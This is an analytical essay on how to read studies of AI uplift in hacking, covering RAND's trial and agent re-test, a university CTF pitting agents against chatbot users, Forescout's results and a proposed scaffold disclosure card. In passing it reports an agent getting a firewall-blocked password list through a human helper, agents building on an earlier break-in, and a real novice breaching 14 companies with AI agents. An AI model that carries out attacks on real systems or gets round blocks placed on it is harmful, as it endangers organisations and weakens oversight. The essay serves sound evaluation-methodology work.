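| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Starting point | Presumably a fresh target | At least once, a target that another model had partly broken into |
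| Result | Share of people who completed each chain | Whether the agent solved each challenge |

The change of operator is easy to overlook. The re-test's four authors had all worked on the trial, so they knew the challenges. Even if they put none of that knowledge into a prompt, they may have been better than a novice at noticing that a process had hung or leaving the agent alone when it was on the right track.

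One model found and used progress that a different model had left on the target, which lowered its time and cost figures. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a security finding, since a real attacker's agent could also build on an earlier break-in that nobody had fully cleaned up. In a comparison with human participants, though, it is contamination, and resetting the target before every run would have prevented it.

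The results in the last row measure different things. The trial's main finding is a difference between people with and without AI, whereas the re-test measured what an agent could do, with no control group. "No significant uplift" and "solved everything" therefore shouldn't be compared directly. The re-test should instead be compared with the completion rate of the people who had chatbots. On the harder chains, completion rises from almost none to all. The increase is smaller on the easiest chain because some chatbot users completed it.

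### The two missing cells

RAND's reports fill two cells of a grid of models and interfaces:

| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Almost nobody completed the harder chains | Missing |
| 2026 models | Missing | All challenges solved |

Suppose c% of people could complete the harder chains using the 2026 models in a chat window. Moving from chatbot to agent would then add about 100 − c percentage points with those models, and the newer models would add about c points in chat. RAND's results are compatible with any c from 0 to 100, so the agent could account for none of the improvement, all of it, or any share in between.

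Other studies suggest what the missing cells might contain. In the university competition that Tang and colleagues studied, Claude Code running Opus 4.1, one of the models available to RAND's chatbot users, solved 8 of 17 new challenges. An older model working as an agent would therefore probably have solved some of RAND's challenges, although a complete attack chain may be harder than a typical competition task.

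The nearest evidence on newer models in chat comes from biology. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the conversations from a 2025 laboratory trial by Active Site. The models had often given novices wrong advice, for instance about which DNA fragments to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. If advice on hacking also became more accurate, chatbot users would have gained part of the improvement that RAND found.

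RAND could fill the "old model as agent" cell without recruiting anyone, provided that Anthropic still offers the older model. Running Claude Code with Opus 4.1 on all 17 of Tang and colleagues' challenges cost about $220, going by the average costs they report. Filling the other cell requires recruiting participants. A cheaper first step would be to copy the biology study by sending the questions from RAND's trial to a 2026 model and having experts grade the answers. This would show whether the advice had improved, but not whether participants could have followed it. It would also work best for the first question in each conversation, since every later question depends on what the old model had said.

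### What the RAND reports support

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. That conclusion is about a whole product, so it doesn't depend on the missing cells. It goes slightly beyond the evidence, since no novices took part in the re-test. But the prompts required no expertise and the human help was slight, so a novice who could spot a stuck process would probably do nearly as well.

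At least one real case shows that the problem isn't limited to practice challenges. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that a beginner had breached 14 companies while AI agents did most of the work. The hacker also left large gaps in his own security. One case can't show how often beginners succeed, and the ones who make the news may be unusual.

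Much practical advice depends little on what caused the improvement. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardened test network.

The reports don't support any claim about how much of the improvement came from letting the AI run commands itself. Someone who wanted to restrict agents but leave chatbots alone would need to know that amount. Sperisen and colleagues put "AI agents" in their title, and a reader could easily conclude that the agent made the difference. They also describe the change more broadly, as one in AI capabilities between 2025 and April 2026, and the evidence fits that description better.

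Success on these challenges also doesn't necessarily mean that a real attack would succeed, because the targets were passive and nobody was watching for an intruder. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that AI may also be helping defenders, and recommend future tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

### The same models on both sides

The university competition comes closer to a fair comparison because both sides had access to the same models. Tang and colleagues, from William & Mary and IBM Research, gave 41 of the 95 competitors a chat assistant called CTFriend. They also tested four agents with each of three Claude models on the same 17 challenges, worth 7,700 points in total. The table gives the number of challenges solved.

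| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 | 49% |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 | 43% |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 | 27% |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12% |
| Average | 49% | 35% | 15% | 33% |

The best combination, the proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600 and would have come third.

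In this grid the agent matters about as much as the model, although Tang and colleagues call the model the dominant bottleneck. Average solve rates range from 15% to 49% across models and from 12% to 49% across agents. Without Haiku 3.5, the weakest model, the gap between the best and worst models shrinks to 13 points, while the gap between the best and worst agents grows to 50. The Haiku column does support their narrower point that good software can't make up for a weak model.

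The agents differed in more than their scaffolds. The proprietary agent's own developers ran it, on a server with 64 processor cores and 756 GB of memory. Claude Code and the NYU agent ran on a virtual machine with 8 cores and 7.4 GB, and the Cybench agent ran on a Mac. Processing power can matter in hacking. On one challenge, Claude Code and the NYU agent both found a hash, which is a scrambled form of a password, but couldn't crack it. Cracking a hash usually means trying many possible passwords, which a faster machine can do more quickly.

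### Checking the scoreboard

Second place went to the best of 12 combinations, which nobody could have identified in advance, so the ranking is less decisive than it sounds. The average combination solved about 33% of the challenges, compared with about 25% for the average team. The human scoreboard also can't be read as a ranking of CTFriend users, because more than half of the competitors weren't in the study. Some of those teams may have used other AI tools or none.

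The reported gaps by type of challenge also need careful reading. Tang and colleagues put the agents ahead by 55.6 points in the "other" category and behind by 10.5 points in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). These figures are sums of the gaps on five and three challenges, respectively, so the average gaps are about 11 and 3.5 points.

The agents' speed advantage may also be smaller than it looks. The best agent reportedly reached its score in roughly four hours of running time, while the human teams had 24 hours. But its average times per challenge add up to nearly 15 hours for all 17 challenges. The four-hour figure probably leaves out much of the time the agent spent on challenges it never solved. The reported cost of about $95 does match the total of the average costs for all 17 challenges.

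### Did bad prompting hold people back?

Tang and colleagues argue that poor prompts and missing context often limited the human teams more than the models' reasoning did, and that agents avoided this problem by writing their own prompts. This is plausible, but it assumes that prompting was the main difference between the two sides.

The models matched in principle, but participants could choose among the three, and some may have picked Haiku, with which even the best agent solved only 3 challenges. Tang and colleagues also mention open-source models in CTFriend and support for models from Google and OpenAI, so the models may have matched less closely. A count of the messages sent to each model would show which ones participants used.

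The tools differed more. CTFriend could search a store of CTF documents, which may have given its users an advantage, but the users ran the commands themselves. The two best agents could use the terminal directly and install whatever programs they needed. Agents also had up to three attempts at each challenge. The researchers gave CTFriend users a two-minute training video, whereas they wrote six versions of Claude Code's prompt and reported the results of the best one.

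The best agent's instruction weakens the prompting explanation. Its developers say they simply told it to "solve the challenge" and gave it the description and files. CTFriend users most often did almost the same thing, pasting in the whole challenge with a request such as "solve this." The wording of the first request therefore can't explain much of the gap. What happened afterwards could, including the scaffold's built-in prompts, which encouraged long-term planning, and the AI's direct access to the results of its commands.

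Other evidence does suggest that human skill matters. Participants with more AI experience succeeded more often, and they used deliberate prompting techniques in 66% of cases, compared with 23% for those with little experience. Of the participants with neither AI nor CTF expertise, 85% solved at most one challenge. But experience wasn't randomly assigned, so the more experienced participants may have succeeded more often because of other skills.

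The challenge author also read a small sample of the logs. On a hard challenge involving unfamiliar hardware, one team that added its own knowledge got further than any of the agents examined. When people only pasted in the challenge, the assistant did no better than an agent working alone. Users' own knowledge clearly helped in those conversations, but the sample is too small to show how much of the overall gap it explains.

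To separate the causes, researchers could randomly give half of the chat users an assistant with a shell while keeping the model and training the same. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026), a paper on an agent that finished first among student teams, proposes a similar experiment on the narrower question of whether agents do better with structured tools or a plain shell. Both groups of agents would have the same challenges and installed programs, and the researchers would repeat the test with different models.

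### When human help is really a change of permissions

After the competition, the proprietary agent's developers returned to the five challenges it had failed, this time with a person watching who could step in. The person and the agent solved two more, raising the score from 4,900 to 5,700, which would have won the competition. Tang and colleagues call this "pair hacking" and see it as evidence that people and agents work well together.

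They describe what the person did in one of the two challenges, where the agent had wasted its budget on a program that needed a screen. The person told the agent to study the program's code instead, and supplied a common list of passwords that a firewall had blocked the agent from downloading. Finally, the person suggested looking more widely through the code, and the agent found the calculation it needed to recover the flag.

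Two of these interventions were advice, but supplying the blocked password list changed the agent's access. An unrestricted agent might have downloaded the list itself. The agent also got another try at challenges it had already failed, and it might have succeeded on a further attempt without human help. The extra 800 points therefore combine the effects of human judgement, the supplied list and a retry. Rerunning the agent alone on the same five challenges, with the password list already on the machine, would show how much the person's judgement added.

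Blocked or missing tools caused other failures. The NYU agent couldn't solve the web challenges because its network tool didn't support interactive sessions, and some agents lacked the administrator rights that certain programs need. Tang and colleagues conclude from the agents' high scores that problems with the environment didn't hurt performance. But the scores could still have been higher, and the team's own logs include solutions that failed because of the environment, so the agents were probably somewhat better than the scoreboard suggests.

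### Forescout's move from chat to agents

Forescout, a security company, changed the model and the interface together, much as RAND did. In 2025 its researchers prompted models by hand and carried out the models' instructions themselves. In 2026 they gave agents a shell and asked them to work alone. Forescout reports that 55% of the earlier models failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed at writing exploits, while all of the 2026 models found the vulnerabilities and half wrote a working exploit.

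Those percentages come from different kinds of models. The first set had 50, including poor ones sold on criminal forums. The second had eight, which Forescout picked from updated versions of the previous year's best performers and from models that did well on other benchmarks. But among the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, success on the harder exploit task fell, from two of the three in chat in 2025 to one as an agent in 2026.

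The two models that fell back did so for different reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex refused the task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because nobody was there to correct small mistakes, and Forescout saw it stray from its plan after minor syntax errors. An agent can therefore do worse than a chatbot when the chatbot's user is an experienced researcher. Forescout also sells AI security agents and device-tracking software, and it advises customers to use AI for defence and to know what is on their networks. That is a reason to look closely at the headline percentages, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

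### A checklist for readers

Zhang and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an agent's score should attach a card describing the scaffold. The card has seven layers, each with a minimum set of details, and is meant to make the setup visible without forcing everyone to use the same one. The warning signs in the last column adapt the card to comparisons of chatbot users and agents.

| Layer | Details to look for | Warning sign |
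|---|---|---|
| Execution | Machine, sandbox, file and network access, time and step limits | The arms used different machines, or one started from a partly solved target |
| Tool | List of tools, their format, how errors reach the model | No description beyond "an agent" or "a chatbot with tools" |
| Context | Length limit, summaries, search, memory between tasks | Only one arm could search a store of documents, or some people kept one conversation for every challenge |
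| Scheduling | Stopping rule, retries, delegation, returning to an earlier state | Several agent attempts count as one, but each person had one session |
| Observability | Logs and transcripts that others can check | Nobody can tell which model answered, or separate refusals from failures |
| Verification | How the software checks actions and answers | One arm could guess flags freely, or an AI's own report of success counted as success |
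| Governance | Permissions, blocked actions, points where a person must approve | Someone got around a block for the agent, and the result counts as human advice |

Another warning sign is that chatbot users carry context from one challenge into the next. In the university competition, a few inexperienced users kept the same conversation going for most of the event, although the researchers had told them not to, and the model's context filled with old material from other challenges. Agents started each challenge separately.

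The card describes software, so a study with human participants needs some further checks:

| Item | Details to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and safeguards in each arm, and which models people actually used | Only a product name, or a free choice of model in one arm |
| People | Skill, training, familiarity with the challenges | Novices used the chatbot and researchers ran the agent |
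| Preparation | Hours spent and prompts tried for each arm | The best of several agent prompts competes with people who had almost no training |
| Comparison | Which combinations of model and interface the study tested | An old chatbot against a new agent, with the whole gap credited to the agent |
| Score | The same measure for everyone, including failed runs | The best agent against the average person, or different measures in each arm |

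A complete card can still describe an unfair comparison, because a company could test ten scaffolds and publish only the best one, with every setting truthfully disclosed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not stop people from choosing a scaffold that makes their results look better. Readers therefore also need to know how many setups the researchers tried. With a proprietary agent like the one that scored 4,900 points, outsiders may not be able to fill in much of the card.

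If logs are available, they can help explain a gap between agents and chat users. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring a recovery rate, the share of errors after which an agent makes progress again within a given number of steps. Researchers could calculate the same rate for chat users by counting exchanges instead of steps. If agents recovered from 80% of errors within five steps and chat users from only 30%, recovery would be a likely reason for the agents' lead. This would be a correlation, and testing whether recovery caused the lead would require changing how one arm handles errors.

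A comparison with warning signs can still support some conclusions, depending on which way each problem pushes the result. In the university competition, blocked tools lowered the agents' scores, so they can't explain why the best agents beat most teams. The three attempts and the choice among six prompts favoured the agents, so they could explain part of that lead. In RAND's re-test, the experienced operators and the partly broken target both favoured the agent, but probably not by enough to explain the rise from almost no successes to a complete set. The newer model could explain it, so the missing cells matter more than the other problems.
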